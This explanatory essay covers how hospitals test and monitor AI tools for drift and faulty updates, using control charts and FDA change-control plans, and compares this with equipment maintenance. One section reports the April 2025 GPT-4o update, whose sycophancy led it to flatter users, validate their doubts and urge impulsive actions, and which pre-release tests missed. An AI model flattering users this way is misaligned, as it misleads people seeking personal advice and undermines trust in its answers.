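When a hospital tests at the moment of a change, both versions are available and can be run on the same patients, so it needs fewer bleeds to detect a drop in sensitivity. If sensitivity falls from 90 to 87 percent because the new version misses 4 percent of bleeds that the old one caught and catches 1 percent that the old one missed, the hospital would need about 430 bleeds, compared with 1,770 in each test when the patients differ. The advantage shrinks if the versions disagree more often. With 6 percent lost and 3 percent gained, the hospital would need about 780 bleeds.

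If the new version passes, the organization releases it, perhaps to one department first, and tells users what has changed. It also keeps the old version ready, along with everything that version depends on, so that it can switch back if something goes wrong, which engineers call a *rollback*. Hardware has no close equivalent, since a technician can't return a worn component to an earlier condition.

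### Getting updates approved in advance

When a manufacturer changes an AI tool that the FDA regulates as a medical device, it must generally make a new submission if the change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. If a manufacturer wanted to retrain its model twice a year, the submissions could take more effort than the retraining, so some manufacturers would probably leave an outdated model in place.

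A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes its planned updates and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and updates that follow the plan need no further submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. In separate draft guidance, the FDA has proposed such plans for medical devices in general.

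The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from more makes of scanner, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and it sets the pass marks beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address those risks.

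The manufacturer of the brain-bleed tool might plan to retrain the model once a year on scans from more hospitals. It might promise to release each new version only if it flags at least 90 percent of the bleeds in a test set from hospitals that supplied no training data. Releasing a version that flagged only 88 percent would violate the plan, and the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded and could seek an injunction or seize it. A version that also detected skull fractures would probably need a new submission, however well it performed, because updates under a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

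In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer of an AI device sets the pass mark for an update before making it, much as a defibrillator's manufacturer sets the range of joules for its test shocks. The manufacturer therefore can't quietly lower the mark after a disappointing result. But the manufacturer also chooses the test data, so a hospital still needs its own test. The FDA recommends that the labeling tell users about the plan, describe the updates made under it and explain how users will learn of them, for example through a version history. A hospital that wants to test each version before using it needs to hear about the update before it is installed.

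The FDA will also consider plans for updates that install automatically or differ between hospitals. Their frequency can range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation to new data. Testing after each change is impractical for a model that adapts continuously, so someone would have to set limits on how much the model can change and monitor whether it stays within them.

### Whether existing controls are enough

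The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency observed that many of these devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It listed changes in patients, clinical practice, data and user behavior as possible causes of a decline in performance. All of these changes can happen while the software stays the same. The FDA also asked which metrics people use, where they get their data, what prompts a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance falls. It stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

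The trade publication MedTech Dive reported more than 100 comments. Device companies and their trade groups mostly answered that the existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes several of them. The Advanced Medical Technology Association argued against new frameworks specifically for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed duties in ISO 13485 that already apply to every device, including gathering feedback, handling complaints and dealing with products that don't meet their specifications. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

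A "locked" AI model doesn't change by itself, but its performance can still drift when its patients or users change. According to MedTech Dive, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale, whereas models that keep learning might need special measures. This would follow if an AI tool could get worse only when someone changed it.

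Users don't notice hidden failures, so complaints are also a poor way to find them. Existing controls would probably deal better with a botched update, since users are more likely to notice a sudden change. The trade groups also have an interest in the answer, because their members would pay for much of any new monitoring.

Hospitals wanted more monitoring, with vendors responsible for it. The American Hospital Association (2025) told the FDA that many AI systems are "black boxes," which makes it harder for hospitals to find their flaws. It asked for standards that would set performance metrics and thresholds for further evaluation, and require vendors to keep users informed. A manufacturer's duties could range from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on the risk. The association also said that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may not have the staff to do this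 work themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing after a change helps only if the test can find the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, a tendency to please the user that researchers call *sycophancy*. This behavior was a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

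OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It ran safety tests and stored tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, had experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The stored tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results with users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

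The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The change triggered testing, but the tests missed the fault. One reason may be that OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, such as training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users was also badly suited to finding this fault, because people often like flattery and a more sycophantic model could well do better.

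An annual test with the same questions would also have missed the fault, so the episode isn't evidence for testing on a fixed schedule instead. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring real use for two days, and limited the harm by restoring an earlier version. Afterward it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers look good. Regression tests usually improve this way, with each missed fault becoming a new test, though the next fault may also be one that nobody has thought to test for.

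### When nobody tells the buyer

OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A company whose staff used ChatGPT would have had no reason to test anything that Thursday. The main objection to relying on change-triggered tests is that a buyer can't test after a change it doesn't know about.

Even the seller of an AI device may not know that the underlying model has changed. For example, a manufacturer might build a tool that drafts radiology reports using another developer's general-purpose model. If the developer changes the model without notice, the manufacturer may find out only when the reports get worse, and the hospital may find out later still. A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), lists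 changes in third-party models among the risks of AI devices, along with a lack of version control when someone modifies a model or device.

Supporters of change-triggered testing can reply that buyers should deal with this in the contract. A hospital could require the vendor to name the exact version it supplies, keep that version fixed and give, say, 60 days' notice before replacing it. During the notice period, the hospital could run both versions on the same stored scans. The contract would have to define a change broadly enough to include changes to the image-resizing program, the flagging threshold and any outside model the tool depends on. The vendor would then need similar promises from its own suppliers.

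Such a contract would help, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers, while a large hospital group can probably negotiate these terms. Vendors also can't keep every old version running forever, and an urgent security fix can't wait 60 days. The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents some of the people who work with these tools, called for regulatory help in its comments to the FDA (2025). It asked for openness about device updates, including retraining and any resulting shifts in performance, and for set triggers for validating a device again.

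Even with a good contract, the buyer needs a way to check that the vendor is keeping its promise. The cheapest way is probably to rerun the reference set at regular intervals, since different scores would reveal an unreported change. So a hospital that otherwise tests only after changes would still need to run at least this test on a schedule.

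## The case for continuous monitoring

A hospital that can't count on hearing about every change could watch for the effects. If a vendor replaces the model in the brain-bleed tool without notice, or the emergency department starts scanning a different mix of patients, the share of scans the tool flags may shift within days. A hospital that records this share every week could notice the shift without knowing its cause or waiting for an annual test.

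Supporters of continuous monitoring want live measurement to be the main safeguard and scheduled tests to be secondary. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) argue for this in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, a review of AI tools that advise clinicians. They say that hospitals inherited their audit methods from software that stayed the same in a fairly stable setting, and that those methods don't suit AI tools.

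Al-Horani and Tadesse propose tracking each tool in real time and acting when a measurement crosses a limit. They track inputs with the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, staff divide an input such as age into bins, compare the share of recent patients in each bin (*a*) with the share at baseline (*b*), and add up (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*) over all the bins. An index above 0.1 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.2 triggers retraining.

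The other limits concern results:

- a fall of more than 5 percent in the AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it
- a change of more than 20 percent in the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too timid
- a rise of more than 15 percent in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0)

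Al-Horani and Tadesse's framework has three alert levels: yellow to investigate, orange to recalibrate the model, and red to return to an earlier version. A person reviews the case before anything changes. They say that hospitals must adjust the alert limits to their own patients and that the framework still needs validation. They also recommend scheduled retraining every 6 to 12 months. The full version needs a dedicated operations team, which they acknowledge could be too expensive for rural hospitals.

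### What a hospital can measure during use

| Measurement | When it arrives | What a change can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image settings, patients' ages and missing values | At once | The tool is getting different or incomplete data |
| Outputs, such as flags and scores | Within seconds or minutes | Something has changed in the data, the patients or the software |
| Clinicians' overrides and corrections | Minutes to days | Users agree with the tool more or less often than before |
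| True outcomes, such as a confirmed diagnosis | Hours to months | The tool's accuracy has changed, if the outcomes are complete and the tool hasn't influenced them |

Even counting how often an algorithm runs can be useful. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs of two of them dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text label on a type of MRI scan, so the routing software stopped sending those scans to the algorithm. Both algorithms might well have passed a test on stored scans, because the fault was in the delivery of new ones.

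Missing data can also be an early warning. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. In all four, predicted risks tended to be less reliable when more inputs were missing. The same was true of late data in three of them. Clinicians' overrides, which the organization logged for two systems, had no clear link with reliability. These are associations at a single organization, but missing inputs are easy to count, and counting them doesn't require waiting for a diagnosis.

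Overrides are hard to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked eight readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI tool's findings on old chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed flat at one trust, but at the other the odds of accepting its findings rose by about 8 percent with each session. Those readers may have learned when to trust the tool or started checking less carefully. The study couldn't distinguish the two because it had no correct answers to compare with.

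### How a control chart works

Any weekly count goes up and down by chance. Manufacturers have used *control charts* since the 1920s to decide when a change is too large to be due to chance.

The first step is to set a baseline from a period when the tool was working normally. Suppose the hospital does about 100 head scans a week. If 10 show a bleed, and the tool flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest, it flags an average of 13.5 scans a week.

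Next come the limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. For a count like this one, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.135 × 0.865) ≈ 3.4 flags

so the limits are about 3.2 and 23.8. The alarm rule is then simple: staff investigate any week with 24 or more flags, or with 3 or fewer. A week with 19 flags is 40 percent above average, but it needs no action, because chance alone produces a count that high a few times a year.

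The limits are wide to keep false alarms rare. With normally distributed data, a three-standard-deviation chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. One weekly chart would therefore give a false alarm about every seven years. But a hospital with 20 AI tools and five charts for each would get one about every four weeks, or about every four days if it checked the charts daily.

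Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) tried control charts at a hospital in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, and report the results in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*. The hospital uses AI to outline organs on scans before radiotherapy, and clinicians correct the outlines. The charts tracked the size of these corrections. The researchers set tighter limits, at two standard deviations, but counted an outline as an outlier only if at least three of four measures fell outside those limits. They also added an alarm for nine points in a row on the same side of the average, which can reveal a smaller shift.

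In six months the charts flagged 93 of 3,093 outlines. Staff checked all 93 and traced 12 to human error. The charts also showed that outlines of the humerus, the upper arm bone, needed much more correction after a software upgrade. This was a real drop in performance, but clinicians noticed it at the same time, so the study doesn't show that the charts detect problems faster than clinicians do. Van Acht and colleagues didn't test how many real problems the charts would miss.

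The baseline can also be unreliable. The Eindhoven team set limits for an organ once they had more than ten outlines of it, though they noted advice that reliable limits need about 300 data points. If a tool is already faulty during the baseline period, the fault will look normal on the chart.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a new scanner setting raises the average from 13.5 flags a week to about 17, a shift of one standard deviation. The ordinary chart would take 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm, because the chart tests each week's count separately and each count looks unremarkable on its own.

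A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the deviations. Staff first choose an allowance, which they subtract each week so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual choice as half the shift that the user wants to catch quickly. Here that is half of 3.4, or 1.7 flags. Each week, staff add the number of flags above 13.5 + 1.7 = 15.2 to the total, or subtract the number below it. If the total would fall below zero, they reset it to zero. In symbols, with *x* for this week's flags,

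new total = max(0, old total + *x* − 15.2)

A common alarm limit is five standard deviations, or about 17 flags.

| Week | Flags | Flags minus 15.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 15 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 19 | +3.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 16 | +0.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 18 | +2.8 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 20 | +4.8 | 13.8 |
| 7 | 17 | +1.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 19 | +3.8 | 19.4 (alarm) |

No single week came near 24 flags, but the CUSUM raised an alarm in week 8. With these settings, it takes about 10 weeks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to SigmaXL's figures, and it gives false alarms no more often than the ordinary chart. A second total, calculated the same way, detects decreases.

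Engineers use CUSUM charts mainly to detect gradual shifts, as Maghsoodloo (2013) notes in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. An ordinary control chart is easier to explain to a busy department and will react at least as quickly if flags suddenly triple. A hospital can run both on the same data.

Luis and colleagues used a CUSUM chart that also adjusts for patients' age and sex. For each X-ray, they estimated how likely the AI was to report a given finding in a patient of that age and sex, then added up the evidence that the odds had doubled or halved. The charts signaled a change for four findings across two AI products. Some of these signals may have been due to chance, since the researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran. They could analyze only one of the two trusts this way, because the monitoring platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days.

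### Where monitoring fits among other kinds of maintenance

*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes monitoring as one of four approaches to keeping a model working.

*Preventive* work happens while developers design the model. They might train the brain-bleed tool to rely on features that look the same on every make of scanner. (Clinical engineers use the word differently, for work done at set intervals.)

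*Preemptive* work prepares for a known upcoming change. For example, if a hospital is about to adopt new diagnosis codes, its staff can translate the codes a model uses before the switch. Like change-triggered testing, this works only if someone knows about the change.

*Responsive* maintenance starts with monitoring data. If a condition gradually becomes more common and a model's predicted risks become too low, the monitoring system triggers an update.

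*Reactive* work starts with a complaint. For example, a radiologist reports that the tool is flagging nearly every scan from one machine, and staff switch it off while they investigate. Davis and colleagues say hospitals have relied on complaints by default but should treat them as a last resort, because by the time someone complains, users may have lost trust in the tool and patients may have been at risk.

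Davis and colleagues think a hospital needs all four, so they give monitoring a smaller role than Al-Horani and Tadesse do. They also warn that a statistically significant change can trigger an update that no clinician would consider necessary.

### How well alarms track accuracy

The chart of weekly flags detects a change in the patients much more easily than a serious loss of accuracy. If the brain-bleed tool's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, the average number of flags falls only from 13.5 to 12.5 a week, and the CUSUM would take about two years to detect the drop. If the tool stays the same but bleeds become half as common, flags fall to about 9 a week and the CUSUM would detect the change in roughly seven weeks. If sensitivity falls to 80 percent while false alarms rise from 5 to about 6 percent of scans without a bleed, the average number of flags doesn't change.

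Experiments have found similar mismatches. For *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran them through two AI models. An alarm on the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes from an image on the way to its answer, went off for 97 percent of the alterations. An alarm on the models' outputs went off for 52 percent.

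The researchers then changed the internal numbers in a way that mathematically could not affect the answers. The internal alarm went off all six times even though nothing was wrong, and the output alarm never did. In another experiment, with two other models, they shifted the outputs directly. The four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate, and the output alarm caught all four while the internal alarm missed them all.

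Output alarms may not be the right choice everywhere. In the main experiment, changes in the outputs best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, but a measure of the internal numbers best predicted the loss of AUROC. The alterations were also artificial, and real changes in a hospital may behave differently.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, Canada. An alarm that combined the images with the model's outputs detected a real change, the arrival of Covid-19, although the model's AUROC stayed about the same. Kore and colleagues still consider such an alarm useful, because a hospital can use it to decide when to re-evaluate a model. But the alarm needed a lot of data. In a separate experiment, it detected a 40 percent increase in the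 proportion of men with 4,000 images, but never with 500. The hospital with the brain-bleed tool would need 40 weeks to collect 4,000 scans.

The most encouraging evidence comes from seven hospitals in Toronto. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients to simulate monitoring a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The monitoring system's alarm used only the model's outputs. The changes it detected coincided with lower accuracy, sometimes much lower for particular groups. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test for heart failure, the AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. The alarm did not go off when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another test. Updating the model after alarms also improved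 its predictions during the pandemic.

The choice of alarm makes a big difference. Al-Horani and Tadesse would retrain a model when the population stability index reaches 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring during which nothing changed. With 50 cases a day, the index exceeded 0.2 on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none.

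Small samples inflate the index. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/*n* for *n* new cases, or 0.18 when *n* is 50. Singh used census data with 14 features, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a hospital, but a department with 100 scans a week should be wary of calculating the index weekly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in the 30 days at every sample size and detected the largest simulated change on up to 90 percent of days.

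Tracking a model's errors instead of its inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several alarms of this kind on simulated data. Even those tuned to stay silent on unchanging data went off when only the inputs had changed, which would have led to unnecessary retraining. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that update as new data arrives. In 12 of the 29 setups, more correct alarms went with a higher error rate, although this result depended considerably on the rule for counting an alarm as correct.

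This suggests that an alarm should lead to a test before anyone retrains the model. If the number of weekly flags jumps, the hospital can rerun the reference set and have an expert check some recent scans. A false alarm then takes up a few hours of staff time, whereas needless retraining could make a good model worse.

### Outcomes that arrive late or that the model has changed

True outcomes are the most direct measure of accuracy. If the brain-bleed tool went from missing one bleed in ten to missing two in ten, the hospital would have about two missed bleeds a week instead of one. That is a shift of about one standard deviation, so a CUSUM of missed bleeds would take roughly 10 weeks to detect it, compared with two years for a CUSUM of flags. These figures are rough because the counts are small. The hospital can count missed bleeds this promptly because a radiologist reads every scan within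 hours.

For many tools, the wait for outcomes is longer. In Kopanitsa's study, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days. In the outpatient clinics, a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. When confirmation takes two months, continuous monitoring of accuracy is in practice a series of delayed tests. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that methods that depend on such delayed outcomes suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

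The choice of measure can add to the delay. In two of Kopanitsa's systems, the predicted risks became unreliable within the first six months, while the AUROC stayed close to its original value. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have discovered the problem later.

Monitoring is harder when a model's predictions change the outcomes. Suppose a tool correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40 percent risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases, so 20 patients develop sepsis instead of 40. The predictions now look twice as high as they should be, even though they were accurate and helped doctors prevent sepsis.

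If staff respond by recalibrating the tool, its risk estimate for similar patients will be 20 percent. If the hospital sends alerts only for estimates above 30 percent, doctors will no longer get one for these patients. Without early treatment, the sepsis rate among them will return to 40 in 100. Al-Horani and Tadesse list this kind of feedback among the ways clinical AI can fail.

The tool can also look better than it is. Doctors order more tests after an alert, so they find more of the cases the tool flagged. If the tool misses a patient with mild sepsis and nobody orders a test, the record shows no sepsis and the miss counts as a correct answer. Collecting more of the same records won't fix this. A hospital could withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and compare the results, but few doctors would agree to that for a dangerous condition.

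Radiologists in the UK are debating whether AI could report normal chest X-rays with no human reader. The hospital would have no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. If one in 200 of those shows a serious abnormality, radiologists would have to read about 600 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

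## What scheduled maintenance finds in hospital equipment

Medical physicists and radiologists modeled their scheduled tests of AI on those for hospital equipment. That makes sense only if the equipment tests are worth doing, but most of them find nothing wrong. If a hospital inspects 400 defibrillators twice a year and 780 of the 800 inspections find no fault, it may reasonably wonder whether inspecting each one once a year would be enough.

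The engineers at Care New England thought that about 60 percent of their devices could safely come off the manufacturer's schedule. To check a claim like that, a hospital needs to know why its devices failed and whether maintenance could have prevented it, but service records usually show only what the technician replaced. Binseng Wang, a clinical engineer in the US equipment-service industry, cites a review of such records in which circuit boards were the most commonly replaced part. That finding doesn't help hospitals plan maintenance, because circuit boards fail unpredictably and replacing them all early would cost too much.

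### One cause for each fault

Wang and his colleagues developed *evidence-based maintenance*, in which a hospital bases maintenance on the recorded causes of past failures rather than on habit or the manufacturer's interval alone. Wang explained in 24x7 in 2016 that engineers treat each device as a "black box". They don't need to know every way an infusion pump can break, and manufacturers often keep that information confidential. They compare ways of maintaining the pumps and prefer the one that leads to the fewest failures that maintenance could have prevented.

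To count those failures, the technician records one cause code after each repair or scheduled visit. If a device has several faults, the technician records the code for the most serious one.

| Cause | Recorded at | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem found | Either | The device passes, or the reported fault doesn't recur | None |
| Unpreventable | Repair | An electronic component fails at random | Consider another model next time |
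| Preventable | Repair | An oxygen sensor wears out as expected | Review the schedule |
| Use | Repair | Someone drops the device | Advise users and building staff |
| Service | Repair | A technician leaves the heat shield off a lamp | Train technicians |
| Potential | Scheduled visit | A power cord is fraying but still works | Review the schedule |
| Evident | Scheduled visit | Users knew of a fault but didn't report it | Ask users to report faults |
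| Hidden | Scheduled visit | Current leaks at a level only an analyzer can detect | Review the schedule |
| Battery | Either | A battery fails before its replacement date | Advise users and buyers |
| Accessory | Either | An oximeter's finger probe breaks | Advise users and buyers |

An eleventh code covers network failures. Wang kept the list short because, in his experience, a long one confuses staff and leaves too few cases under each code to analyze.

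The responses in the table come from Bruch, Zakutney and Chan (2017), in *Implementation of Evidence-Based Maintenance at the University of Ottawa Heart Institute*. They also show how to turn codes into yearly rates. For scheduled visits, the share of visits with a given code serves as the estimate. Repair records cover only devices that broke, so for repairs the calculation is

yearly rate = share of repairs with the code × repairs per device per year

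Suppose a hospital has 100 infusion pumps and repairs 40 in a year, and 4 of the 40 failures were preventable. The preventable failure rate is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4 percent of pumps a year. The hospital then adds up the rates for preventable, potential, hidden and service-induced failures, the four causes used to judge the maintenance itself. It keeps or strengthens the maintenance schedule if the total is high, and can try doing less if the total is low.

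In Ottawa, scheduled maintenance over about two years found no failures in external pacemakers, which pace the heart from outside the body. The department concluded that it could inspect them once a year instead of every six months. Bruch and colleagues don't report how many pacemakers they had, so the result is hard to interpret. If 50 pacemakers go two years without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent a year.

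Hospitals often have too few service records for a given type of device. Wang estimates that a typical device generates about two a year, one from a repair and one from a scheduled visit. A hospital with 100 identical devices can collect enough data in a year, but one with a dozen needs several years or has to pool its records with other hospitals.

The accuracy of the codes also depends on the technicians' judgment. One technician replied to Wang that a particular error on one make of infusion pump nearly always means a nurse has pulled on the line and broken a stud inside. The manufacturer repairs the pump and lists a replaced part, so most hospitals record a component failure. In Wang's scheme, that fault would probably count as unpreventable, even though better handling would have prevented it.

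### Five years of records from Florence

The most detailed test of the method comes from Careggi University Hospital in Florence, Italy, which has 1,367 beds and about 16,000 devices. *Evidence-based medical equipment management* (Iadanza, Gonnelli and colleagues, 2019) applied Wang's codes to the hospital's records from 2012 to 2016. It covered 13 classes of equipment, each with more than 40 units in surgery and intensive care. The equipment in those departments had 3,581 repair calls and 6,246 scheduled visits over the five years. The researchers read each technical report and assigned a code, consulting the hospital's technicians about ambiguous cases. They excluded 14 percent of the data because the reports gave too little information. This could have biased the results in either direction, since a technician might write a short report because nothing was wrong or because the repair was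 urgent.

Scheduled visits rarely found a fault. The average share of visits that found one ranged from zero for aspirators and telemetry units to 4.3 percent for pulse oximeters. Weighted by number of visits, the average across all classes is about 2 percent, or roughly 120 faults in five years. Users reported more than 20 times as many real faults through repair calls.

| Equipment | Scheduled visits that found a fault | Yearly repair calls per device, up to 2 years old | 2–5 years | 5–10 years | Over 10 years |
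|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximeters | 4.3% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Defibrillators | 4.2% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Anesthesia machines | 1.8% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Patient monitors | 1.8% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Electrosurgical units | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ventilators | 0.9% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Technicians missed some scheduled visits, mainly because they couldn't find some devices and others were in constant use. In most classes they averaged less than one visit per device per year. The devices they missed could well be the ones most likely to have a fault, in which case the hospital's figures are too low.

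Defibrillators were among the equipment classes in which scheduled visits found the most problems, but the faults were mostly ordinary. In 2016, 93 percent of visits found no problem, about 4 percent found a failed battery and about 3 percent found a potential failure. Those figures account for all the visits, so technicians recorded no hidden failures, such as a weak shock, that year.

Batteries also accounted for 60 percent of defibrillator repair calls in 2015, and for about two-thirds of the hospital's spending on defibrillator maintenance. The hospital planned two visits a year for each defibrillator but achieved this only in 2016, when an outside contractor took over. The defibrillators' failure rate that year was the highest of the five years, so more visits didn't bring an immediate improvement. However, the contractor may have recorded faults more thoroughly, and batteries neglected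 earlier may have been due to fail. Iadanza and colleagues suggest adding specific battery checks to the visits.

Their suggestion exposes a weakness in the Ottawa scheme, which doesn't count battery failures among the causes it uses to judge maintenance. A hospital that followed the scheme strictly could conclude that its defibrillators hardly needed scheduled visits, even though most of their breakdowns came from batteries, which technicians could test and replace on schedule.

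In 684 of the 3,581 repair calls, or 19 percent, the technician found no fault. Users who had misunderstood the device probably made some of these calls, but Wang warns against assuming this, because an intermittent fault may not recur on the technician's bench. Careggi's staff spent only about five days a year on these calls, so the researchers didn't think extra training to prevent them would be worthwhile.

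Iadanza and colleagues expected older devices to fail more often, but found no clear link between age and failure across all 13 device classes. In several classes, the oldest devices broke down less often than those aged 5 to 10. One likely reason is that hospitals scrap their worst machines, so the ones that reach ten years are the sturdiest. Staff may also prefer newer machines and leave the old ones unused. But hospitals shouldn't apply the overall result to every class. Defibrillators over five years old had several times as many repair calls as new ones, and the rate for electrosurgical units rose steadily with age.

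### A first inspection in Istanbul

*Two Different Maintenance Strategies in the Hospital Environment* (Sezdi, 2016) reports test results for older devices at Istanbul University's medical faculty, such as defibrillators, infant incubators and blood pressure gauges. The hospital had repaired this equipment when it broke but had done no preventive maintenance. Of the 589 devices staff tested, 126 failed, or about one in five.

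Fourteen of the 86 defibrillators failed. Three didn't work at all, three had a low battery, two had faulty electrodes and one had a faulty paddle. Two measured the heart rate wrongly, and two couldn't time the shock to the heartbeat, which some abnormal rhythms require. Only one delivered the wrong energy. Sezdi calls all of these hidden failures, but a user would notice a defibrillator that didn't work at all. One energy fault in 86 devices is too few to estimate a rate from, since the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6 percent.

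Of the 52 electrosurgical units, which use electric current to cut tissue and stop bleeding, 14 failed. Several delivered too much or too little power for cutting or sealing.

The staff then began preventive maintenance, replacing batteries before they ran out and changing worn pedals and electrodes. After six months they tested the defibrillators and electrosurgical units again, and most of the faults had gone. The exceptions included the defibrillator that delivered the wrong energy and the two with timing faults, which had to go to the manufacturer's technicians.

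This shows that inspecting neglected equipment and repairing what fails improves its condition. Because the technicians also repaired existing faults, we can't tell whether preventive maintenance stopped new ones from appearing. To separate the two effects, Sezdi would have had to repair every device, give preventive maintenance to only half, and compare the halves.

The difference between Florence and Istanbul may be largely due to faults that built up before inspection. Suppose 2 percent of working defibrillators develop an unreported fault each year. After eight years without an inspection, about 15 percent will be faulty, close to the 16 percent in Istanbul. If the hospital repairs them all and inspects every year from then on, each inspection will find faults in only about 2 percent. A first inspection can therefore find many more faults than later ones, even if devices keep failing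 at the same rate.

### Doubts from aviation

Airlines began to question scheduled maintenance well before hospitals did. They had long assumed that every part had a right age for overhaul and that earlier overhauls made an aircraft safer. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a study of United Airlines' experience written for the US Department of Defense, undermined this belief.

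For each type of part, they plotted the probability of failure in the next interval, given that the part had survived so far. In symbols, for a part of age *t* and an interval of length *d*, that is

P(fails between *t* and *t* + *d* | still working at *t*)

If parts wear out, this probability rises with age. Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* reports that 89 percent of the items had no age at which wear-out set in. It also reports that only 4 percent followed the "bathtub" curve many engineers expected, with many early failures, then few for a long stretch, then more as parts wore out.

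Replacing a part that doesn't wear out doesn't reduce failures, and can increase them. Suppose a part has a 1 percent chance of failing in every 100 hours of flying, however old it is. A mechanic who replaces it after 1,000 hours installs another part with the same 1 percent chance. But suppose some new parts are defective or are installed badly, so that the chance is 3 percent in the first 100 hours and 1 percent in every 100 hours after that. If mechanics leave 100 old parts in place, about 10 will fail in the next 1,000 hours, compared with about 12 if they replace them all.

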